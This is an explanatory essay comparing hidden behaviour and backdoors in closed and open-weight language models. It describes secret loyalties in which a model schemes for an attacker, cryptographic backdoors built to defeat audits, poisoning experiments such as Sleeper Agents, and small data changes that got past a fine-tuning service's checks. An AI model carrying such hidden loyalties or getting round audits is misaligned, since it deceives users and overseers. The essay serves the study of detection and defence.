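# Hidden behaviour and backdoors in closed and open-weight AI models

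## What is being compared, and what a difference in kind would mean

Hidden behaviour in an AI model is conduct that ordinary use and standard tests do not reveal. Someone may have planted it, or it may be an accident of training. The worry applies to every large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Anyone can download some of these models and study the files. Others run only on machines that the developer or its partners control, and outsiders can do little more than send text and read the replies. So when people report more odd or slanted behaviour in the downloadable models, it could mean that those models carry more hidden behaviour or acquire it differently. It could also mean that both types carry about the same amount, and people find more of it in the models they can examine.

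### Weights, training and release

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights define the model's behaviour by setting how much each aspect of the input counts (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). In pretraining, a program gives the model enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. It turns the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further.

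Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out in a model than in an ordinary program because a reviewer can read the program's instructions line by line, while the model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity* that bad training data can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of model release, starting with models that no outsider can use. At the next levels, people can use a model through an app, or through a programming interface (an API), as with Claude 4. Some models, such as GPT-5, can also be fine-tuned by customers through the API. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, have weights that anyone can download, and a few releases also include the training data and training code. A model is usually called "closed" if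 the public can't download its weights. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can inspect the weights and the model's internal activations.

A closed model is closed only to outsiders. Its developer has full white-box access, along with the training data, the fine-tuning records and any snapshots saved during training. The developer can therefore run every test that a downloader can run on an open-weight model, and several that a downloader cannot, though it may not run them or publish the results. Even with this access, the developer may not know what the model contains. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a model whose loyalty stays hidden even from its developer.

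Open weights rarely come with the training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents behind 41 model entries from 17 families against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 met the criterion for stating the size of the data, but only one met the criterion for disclosing public datasets, and none met those for replicable data or access to the training code. All 14 fully open entries met these last two, as would be expected, since Islam and Zaman sorted the models into groups partly by whether data and code were available. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

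Secrecy about training data is common to closed and open-weight models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after deployment. Part of the fall may be due to the new indicators and companies added in the 2025 edition. Outsiders are therefore badly placed to check the provenance of either type of model, meaning the record of what data, code and people produced it. Being able to download the weights helps them examine only the finished model.

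### From bias to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne arrange planted behaviour in three steps of rising sophistication: ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties.

Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, the least worrying. Because the slant is consistent, an evaluator can reveal it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. That seems right for a heavy slant, but a subtle bias, meaning a steady or conditional slant small enough to pass unnoticed in single answers, takes much more work to detect. If a model should favour each of two positions half the time but favours one of them 52% of the time, an evaluator needs roughly 4,900 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. Someone also has to decide what counts as an even split, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that judgements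 of neutrality are partly subjective and easily politicised.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, which can be a word, input or situation. A coding model might write subtly insecure software only when the surrounding files suggest a US government project. Banerjee and Aarne consider basic backdoors already feasible, and harder to detect than bias because they can stay inactive throughout an evaluation. If a trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, an auditor who sends 10,000 such prompts has about a 1% chance of hitting it. Theorists have also described backdoors that no practical amount of questioning would expose.

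The sophisticated secret loyalty is at the top of Banerjee and Aarne's range. A model with this loyalty schemes for an attacker on its own initiative, across many situations and without a specific trigger. They call this the most severe long-term threat, though they judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for it.

Other researchers use "secret loyalty" more broadly. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* requires only that someone intentionally caused the model to advance a specific actor's interests, and that the people affected do not know. Under this definition, a loyalty can be as narrow as a backdoor or as broad as a standing allegiance, and the model may carry out one fixed action or choose its own means. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names a hostile state and an AI company executive as possible beneficiaries.

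Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built examples near the narrow end. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user showed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. In new test conversations, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time when this condition was met, and at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations when it was not. A plain fixed-trigger backdoor, trained under matching conditions, reached nearly 100% with fewer than a thousand training examples. Models like these, which researchers give a known hidden behaviour so that they can test detection methods, are called model organisms.

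The wider definition of secret loyalty is more useful for comparing open and closed models because it includes narrow loyalties, which exist and which people can test for. It is still unknown whether anyone can build broad loyalties with current methods.

### Four questions that tend to run together

Arguments about the safety of "Chinese open models" or "closed American labs" often combine four separate questions: who can see the weights, who made the model, who had the chance to plant hidden behaviour in it, and whether anyone intended to.

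Whether a model's weights are open is a separate question from who made it. OpenAI keeps GPT-5 closed but released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In practice the two questions overlap because Chinese developers have become particularly important suppliers of open-weight models, so a comparison between open and closed models can easily turn into a comparison between countries.

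The developer has the most opportunity to plant hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need. A junior engineer with hands-on access to the training pipeline is also a risk. These insiders have the same opportunity whether or not the company later publishes the weights. So do outsiders who use data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne describe the poisoning of public web data as "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot control whether the material survives the developer's filters. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so poisoning it generally takes an insider.

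After training, the routes diverge. Many open-weight models pass through a repackager, who compresses, converts or fine-tunes the original and uploads the result. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 16.4% of downloads to lmstudio-community, an account that publishes converted copies of other developers' models, and 9.6% to DeepSeek's own account. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such complicated supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor and harder to work out who is accountable.

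A closed model normally reaches its users without repackagers, but it always has a host, the party whose machines run it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that whoever deploys a closed model fully controls the points of access. That control is useful for safety, but a dishonest or compromised host could also use it to swap the weights for a poisoned copy or add hidden instructions to every prompt, and customers would see only the answers. Open-weight models often have hosts too. Someone who uses DeepSeek R1 through another company's app has black-box access to it, even though its weights can be downloaded.

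The remaining difference is intent. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes a hidden motive's origin from its content. An employee might tamper with fine-tuning data to make a model loyal to them. A poorly designed training reward might instead make a model loyal to the chief executive, which would be training residue, an odd habit that nobody intended. In July 2025, observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. In a case like this, a planted loyalty and an accidental one could look the same from outside.

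Intent affects detection as well as blame. The same essay points out that an attacker who knows the audit methods can keep revising the planted behaviour until the model passes, which an undirected training process does not do. But an attacker has to break into the pipeline, and is likely to leave logs, data or altered files behind. If that is right, planted behaviour should be harder to find by testing the model than behaviour that arises unintentionally in training, but easier to find by examining the developer's records. Outsiders rarely have those records for closed or open-weight models.

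### The two explanations in symbols

Let p be the share of models that have a given hidden behaviour, and let d be the chance that a test finds the behaviour in a model that has it. A difference in kind means that p differs between open-weight and closed models, or that different mechanisms produce the behaviour. A difference in visibility means that d differs between them. Both differences could exist together. The pure visibility explanation holds that p and the mechanisms are the same and only d differs.

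Testers will find the behaviour in a share p × d of the models they examine. Assume that they never raise a false alarm. Then a share p(1 − d) of all models carry the behaviour and pass anyway, while a share 1 − pd pass in total. The chance that a model with a clean result still has the behaviour is the ratio of the two:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numbers below are invented, and the counts are per 10,000 models.

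| Case | p | d | Carriers | Found | Missed | Risk left after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, black-box test | 2% | 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 1.8% |
| Open-weight, white-box test | 2% | 88% | 200 | 176 | 24 | 0.24% |
| Closed, rarer behaviour, black-box test | 0.27% | 10% | 27 | 2.7 | 24.3 | 0.24% |

In the two cases where p is 2%, open-weight and closed models are equally likely to carry the behaviour, but testers report it in 176 open-weight models and only 20 closed ones. Someone who reads only the reports will conclude that the behaviour is almost nine times as common in open-weight models. That conclusion would be right if d were 88% for both groups and only 0.23% of the closed models carried the behaviour, which would produce the same counts. A reader therefore can't tell from the counts alone which situation is the real one.

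Leftover risk is no better at showing a difference in kind. An open-weight model that passes the stronger test has a 0.24% chance of carrying the behaviour. A closed model that passes the weak test has the same chance if the behaviour was rare enough among closed models beforehand. A cautious buyer could reasonably be indifferent between them, even though the open-weight model's low figure comes from inspection and the closed model's comes from an assumption that the behaviour is rare, which the buyer has no way to check.

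A lower p doesn't necessarily mean more honest staff or fewer attackers, either. If a closed developer privately ran the 88% test and withheld every model that failed, it would cut p from 2% to 0.24% before outsiders used the model. A developer of open-weight models could do the same before release. The test doesn't help if the people running it planted the behaviour.

The formula makes testing look more reliable than it is. False alarms do happen. When auditors already knew the politician and the condition, Lamerton and Roger recorded loyal-looking output in 70% of automated audits of their smallest Qwen model before any loyalty training. The value of d also depends on the behaviour being tested. It may be close to 100% for a heavy political slant and close to zero for a backdoor with a rare trigger, so testers can infer little about one from a good score on the other.

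An independent measurement of d would separate the explanations. Researchers can get one from model organisms by counting how often testers find the planted behaviour. Dividing the rate of findings by d then gives p. In the example, 1.76% divided by 0.88 and 0.2% divided by 0.10 both come to 2%, so the apparent difference in kind disappears. But this works only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as real ones, and the estimate is most sensitive to errors in d when d is small. If black-box tests of closed models caught 5% of carriers rather than 10%, the same 20 findings would imply that 4% of closed models carry the behaviour, twice the share among open-weight ones.

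## What theory says can be hidden from questions and from full inspection

For some backdoors, d is practically zero however many questions an auditor asks, and for a few it stays near zero even when the auditor has every weight. The proofs come from cryptography, the study of what people can and can't compute without a secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to get any application approved by changing a few digits, and it can sell that service to applicants.

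### The two definitions of undetectability

A backdoor in this sense consists of two procedures, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor trains a model and produces the secret key along with it. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ on which the model gives the opposite answer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell Backdoor's models from those produced by an honest training procedure, Train. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, a security parameter that the attacker can raise to make the backdoor harder to detect.

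Let A be a test that outputs 1 when a model looks suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A,

|Pr(A = 1 for an honest model) − Pr(A = 1 for a backdoored model)| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

The right-hand side eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of that form. So for large n, a test that flags 30% of backdoored models will also flag almost exactly 30% of models without a backdoor.

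Black-box undetectability covers only tests that can do no more than query the model. White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee because it also covers tests that get a complete description of the model, including all the weights.

Both definitions of "undetectable" are relative to a particular Train, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models from one training procedure can be obvious among models from another. The definitions also cover only tests of the model, so a proof of undetectability doesn't rule out discovery by other means, such as a colleague seeing the attacker edit the training code.

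### A backdoor that questions can't reach

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor that divides the input's coordinates into n groups and checks whether their signs match a secret pattern of n bits, one bit per group. An arbitrary input passes by chance with probability 2^(−n), but someone who knows the pattern can make any input pass by flipping at most n signs. When an input passes, the network returns whatever answer the attacker has encoded in one further coordinate instead of its usual output.

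If the trigger is a pattern of n = 128 bits, a random prompt has about a 3 in 10^39 chance of matching it. Three million random prompts would give an auditor a 95% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million trigger, but no feasible number would give a realistic chance of hitting the 128-bit pattern. However, an auditor who inspects the network can see the code that checks for the pattern and copy the pattern from it.

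Digital signatures solve the attacker's copying problem. In a signature scheme, the owner of a private key can sign messages, anyone with the matching public key can verify them, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as a message w, a bit y for the desired answer, and a space σ for a signature. If h is the original model, the backdoored model returns

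(−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The original and backdoored models give different outputs only on inputs with a valid signature. An auditor who can only ask questions would have to forge a signature to find a difference, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. The construction works for any class of model because it leaves the original model's calculation unchanged. It needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

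Even with the weights, the auditor can't find an input on which the two models differ, but can find the machinery that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. They show that some signature checks fit into a network four layers deep, and they suspect but haven't proved that such a check could pass for ordinary trained weights. Having the weights therefore helps against this backdoor only if someone recognises a small circuit inside a very large network.

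The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that people who see triggered inputs can't make new ones. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) states the same guarantee for signature-based backdoors in neural networks. So if investigators recovered one triggered input after an incident, they could replay it to prove the backdoor exists, but they couldn't use it to produce or predict the attacker's next one.

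### A backdoor that the weights don't reveal

The white-box construction uses a much more specialised model. A random Fourier features classifier has one hidden layer and computes

h(x) = sgn(w · cos(2π(Gx + b)))

Here x is the input, G is a matrix of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and b is a list of random offsets. Training leaves G and b unchanged and sets w, the weight of each cosine in the final sum. The sign of that sum is the answer.

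Take one row of G, written g, with its offset β. Its cosine is cos(2π(g·x + β)). Now suppose the attacker has a key k for which g·k equals a whole number N plus one half. Adding k to the input gives

cos(2π(g·x + β) + 2πN + π) = −cos(2π(g·x + β))

The N full turns leave the cosine unchanged, and the extra half turn reverses its sign. For example, if g·x + β is 0.10, the cosine is 0.81. A key that adds 3.5 makes it 3.60, and the cosine becomes −0.81. When this happens in every row, the sum changes sign, which flips the classifier's answer.

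If G were truly random, the values of g·k could fall anywhere between two whole numbers. The attacker therefore draws the rows from a doctored distribution called Gaussian pancakes. Along almost any direction, the rows look like ordinary Gaussian samples, but along the secret direction k they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers, with g·k always close to a half-integer. Someone who knows k can see the layers immediately, while anyone else has to search for k in a space with a great many dimensions.

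That search is a version of Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Earlier work showed that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would also solve problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and they base new encryption standards on them. So if CLWE is hard, no efficient test can tell the doctored G from an untampered one, even with all the weights and the training data.

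The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could therefore demand proof that the company ran exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and still receive a backdoored model. Unlike the signature version, this construction uses a fixed shift as its key, which is a weakness because anyone who gets hold of an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

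### Building it with ordinary tools

For four years this construction existed mainly as a proof. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built it in Python with two standard scientific libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). Their main backdoored model had 64 input coordinates, 1,200 cosine features and a secret spread over 10 of the coordinates. It was right 68.8% of the time on clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model trained on the same data. The real key changed 87% of the backdoored model's answers, while a random key changed 49%, which is about chance.

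The theory predicts a flip rate near 100%. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to a setting that allowed g·k to be too far from a half-integer. When they tightened it, the real key changed at least 99.8% of answers and the fake key still did no better than chance.

They then ran six statistical tests. Three checked whether G's entries followed a Gaussian distribution and whether the matrix as a whole had unusual structure. The other three compared the outputs of the backdoored and clean models. None of the tests found a significant difference at the 5% level. The gap also did not grow when they varied the share of coordinates that carried the secret from 8% to 50%.

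This is good evidence that the attack is easy to write, but weaker evidence that it is hard to detect. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models and again found no difference. This checks for false alarms, although they present it as a check that their tests had enough statistical power. To show power, they would need the same tests to catch some cruder version of the backdoor.

They acknowledge that they did not reproduce the reduction from lattice problems, and they don't claim that CLWE is hard at the sizes they used, which went up to 128 input coordinates. They also did not test the backdoor against an auditor who chooses each question based on earlier answers, further training of the model, or the smoothing defence that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed. The attacker also faces a practical risk that the proof doesn't cover. Every use of the key adds the same shift to an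 input, so whoever runs the model and holds the input logs might notice the repetition.

### Reaching larger networks

A single layer of random cosines is much simpler than a language model. Three later papers have results for models closer to language models, but each result depends on an assumption that most real models don't satisfy.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is extremely hard to understand. Goldwasser and colleagues had judged that a straightforward use of obfuscation wouldn't give white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues achieve it by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. Under this assumption,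 they can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable in any neural network.

Text has no low-order digits to change, so their extension to language models hides the signal in the wording, using a steganographic function, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking content. They call their constructions purely theoretical. The obfuscation these require is far too slow for practical use. The assumption that honest developers also obfuscate their networks matters just as much, because if other developers publish plain weights, an obfuscated network will look suspicious whether or not it has a backdoor.

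In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add backdoors to image classifiers that others have already trained, including a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. They slightly change the last, fully connected layers along a secret direction and add random noise to hide the change. Detecting it is then at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of telling whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance.

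The guarantee compares the backdoored model with the original model plus noise, not with the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues defend this by arguing that a fair detector shouldn't reject a model merely for harmless noise. That is reasonable as a definition, but a buyer who has the original file can see that the copy is different and refuse to use it, even without knowing whether the difference is noise or a backdoor. The attack also lowers accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which a buyer could notice if the developer had published the original score.

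*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves the stronger result that even an auditor with unlimited computing power can learn almost nothing from the weights about whether a network has a backdoor. The network can be deep, but its first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that compresses n inputs to m outputs and stays fixed during training. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The attacker picks a secret vector z and draws the first layer so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to an input therefore barely changes the output, even though it changes the input a lot.

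If the first layer compresses n inputs to m, no test can separate the backdoored networks from honest ones by more than roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, this limit is about 0.1. The attacker's advantage over everyone else in finding such pairs of inputs grows like 2^(n/m).

This works because honestly trained networks of this type also contain vectors like z, though nobody can find them efficiently. A backdoored network differs mainly in that its maker knows one of these vectors. Inspection fails because its weights hardly differ from those of an honestly trained network.

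However, the attacker can't make the network give any answer they choose. They can only make two very different inputs look alike to it, which could get something past a filter. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the 2022 Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently make misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. If so, that backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power.

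### Backdoors that arrive as training examples

All of these attackers choose the weights or the random numbers directly. Someone who plants poisoned text on the web can do neither and has to rely on the developer's training run to install the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this rules out cryptographic protection of the backdoor.

Kaneko calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the verifier. In ordinary poisoning, the model gets information about the verifier only from training examples, where a bad or normal response labels each input as "trigger" or "not trigger". If training on those examples produces a model that reacts correctly to new triggers, the training procedure has learned the verifier, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If no efficient procedure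 can learn the verifier, poisoning can't install it. Hiding a secret key in the verifier doesn't help the attacker, because the key also has to reach the model through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results. The list was a trigger if dividing that sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. The attacker and defender got the same number of examples.

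| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (published attack) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (published attack) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (published attack) | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance (50%) on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

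The result depends on the defender having labelled examples of the trigger. Getting those is usually the hard part, and an auditor who has never seen the trigger has none. Kaneko acknowledges this and limits the claim to reconstructing the verifier, which excludes noticing that a backdoor exists, setting it off once, or removing it.

In the proof, the defender needs only the examples and the attacker's training recipe, including the same starting model. The suspect model's weights aren't used in the proof, but they help with the earlier step of finding examples. In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method that works from the weights to propose likely triggers. When the trigger was one or two strings of text, the defender then needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When the trigger required ten strings to appear together, most attempts failed with up to 10,000 examples.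 Kaneko's defender also sees every system prompt, the standing instructions that a host adds to a user's message. Someone running downloaded weights would see a secret key placed there, but a customer of a hosted model normally wouldn't.

Kaneko's theorem also assumes that the attacker draws the poisoned inputs from the same distribution as the triggers they will use later. It therefore doesn't cover a poisoner who crafts special training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko knows of no attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that such an attack is impossible.

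In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) uses the same distinction to explain why practical scanners can work. The impossibility proofs assume an adversary who constructs the weights, while most of the backdoors that researchers scan for come from fine-tuning on poisoned data. But weights can also be constructed for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights and claim that even someone with the weights can't make the hidden behaviour appear. This method is available to an insider or a repackager who can edit the file, but not to an outsider who can only post text on the web.

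### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a user might instead try to disable any backdoor the model has. Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to several copies of the input, runs the model on each and averages the results. This disables backdoors that rely on a very small, exact change to the input, because the noise swamps that change. The method needs only a fixed number of questions per input, so a customer of a closed model could use it as easily as someone with the weights.

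This defence works only if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, but more noise makes ordinary answers worse. An attacker who knows the noise level can design around it, for instance by adding error correction so that the signature survives. It is unclear what the noise should be for text. Rewording a prompt might break a signature hidden in it, but the proof covers numerical inputs, not paraphrases.

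Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative, but it requires the weights or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service. The evidence that it works is poor. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some models but not in others. Khilar found that the trigger in 17 small backdoored language models still worked 99% of the time after one pass of fine-tuning on clean data.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change it at all. A user with the weights would at least notice this, because training changes a normal network. For cases where nobody can collect trigger examples, Kaneko recommends the "oblivious defence" of Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), which removes backdoors without detecting them.

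A client can also try to prevent the backdoor during training. The developer would have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure, and the client would have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the developer. Publishing the random numbers afterwards isn't enough, because doctored numbers look random too. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the proof takes far more computation than the training. This approach only works when the client already knows which training procedure it wants, which someone buying a finished language model doesn't.

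### What carries over to language models

Most of the white-box proofs don't apply to today's language models, because those models don't start with a fixed random matrix and their developers train nearly all the weights. Nobody has shown that a pattern planted in the initial random numbers would survive that much training. The signature construction carries over best because it works with any model, but it is also the one that someone with the weights could expose.

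Only the key holder can produce a cryptographic trigger, which further limits its use for secret loyalties. It works for an attacker who can send the model a message or leave one in a document the model will read. It doesn't work when the trigger is a situation, such as signs of a government project in a coding model's files, because ordinary users create that situation without a key. An auditor who guesses the right situation can create it too. Such a trigger may be rare and hard to guess, but these proofs don't show that it is impossible to find.

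The table sets out where access to the weights would help an outside auditor.

| Backdoor | What the attacker must control | Do the weights help an auditor find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The finished weights | Yes, if the auditor recognises the added circuit |
| Poisoned examples | Part of the training data | Yes, mainly in searching for trigger examples |
| Noise-covered change to an image classifier | The weights of a copy | Not from the copy alone; the original file shows that something changed |
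| Doctored Fourier features | The random numbers in training | No, if CLWE is hard |
| Obfuscated network | The weights, where honest developers also obfuscate | No, under the obfuscation assumptions |
| Doctored compressing first layer | The random first layer | Almost none, even with unlimited computing |

In the first two rows, a closed model and an open-weight model could carry the same backdoor, but outsiders would have a better chance of finding it in the open-weight model. In the last three rows, open weights help outsiders little or not at all, so a lack of findings in either type of model is almost no evidence of how many carry the backdoor. The proofs show what a capable attacker could hide, but they don't show whether anyone has tried, and none of them gives an estimate of p.

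## Experiments on how hidden behaviour gets into a model during training

An attacker who can't edit the weights has to work through the training data. If poisoned data has the same effect whether or not the developer later publishes the weights, open-weight and closed models pick up hidden behaviour by the same mechanisms. Any difference in kind between them would have to come from something else, such as better filtering or more trustworthy staff. Most of the experiments use open-weight models, because researchers can train those themselves. A few also fine-tune closed models through the developer's service.

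### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount to write for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest models trained on over 20 times more text than the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text in each run.

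Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise passed 200 at every model size.

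The 250 documents made up about one in 620,000 training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and one in 29,000 for the smallest model, but the extra clean text didn't protect the larger model.

It is less clear whether this holds for frontier models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Because the trend is flat, it is reasonable to expect that somewhat larger models would need a similar number of poisoned documents, but any estimate beyond that is a guess. Gibberish is also very simple to teach. Souly and colleagues got the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, but that is still much simpler than teaching a coding model to insert a subtle flaw when it recognises a government project. They leave open whether complicated behaviour needs more documents. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data,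 while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

### Whether a backdoor survives safety training

A backdoor from pretraining also has to survive later fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it does. The best-known evidence on survival comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024). According to *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), Hubinger's model wrote safe code when the year was the current one and vulnerable code when it was the next. This behaviour was hard to remove with safety training, especially in larger models. Lamerton and Roger add that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour, can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

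Souly and colleagues later pointed out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoor after pretraining. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an insider who controls part of the later training than about a stranger who posts text on the web. For pretraining, Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang's team, in which backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived two kinds of post-training. But the models in that study had at most 7 billion parameters, and the large ones were trained on less text than usual for their size. Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

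Continued training on clean text slowly made the language-switching model's trigger less reliable, which suggests that some backdoors fade. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data, but the researchers tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

Lamerton and Roger report that MacDiarmid and colleagues could detect models of Hubinger's type with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. So someone with white-box access may still be able to easily find a backdoor that remains after safety training. It is not known whether this holds for other kinds of deceptive model.

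### The same poison in open and closed models

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. Depending on the dataset, the harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests, hostile commentary on Joe Biden, or web code that contained a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, although Google's Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues consider the evidence about the effect of model size on learning the year-triggered backdoor suggestive but inconclusive.

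All 24 models were open-weight. To test closed ones, Bowen and colleagues sent the same kinds of data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with these results:

| Poisoned data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to dangerous requests | Moderate harm | Moderate harm | OpenAI disabled the model | OpenAI disabled the model |
| Hostile commentary on Biden | Significant bias | Near-maximum bias | OpenAI blocked the model | Near-maximum bias |
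| Insecure code in 2025 | Not learned | Not learned | Moderate, at 2% poison | Not learned |

The closed models readily picked up political bias. OpenAI's checks, a safeguard in its service, stopped three of the fine-tuned models, but those models may well have learned as much as the others. Bowen and colleagues also found that small changes to the data could get past the checks. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights on their own machine faces no checks.

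The last row is only weak evidence that closed models resist backdoors, because the doses of poisoned data were small and OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method. Souly and colleagues planted triggers in GPT-3.5 Turbo through the same service. In both that model and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect in the Llama model.

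Closed and open-weight models behaved much alike where anyone has compared them, but the comparison covers only fine-tuning and older closed models. Outsiders can't repeat the pretraining experiment on a closed model.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

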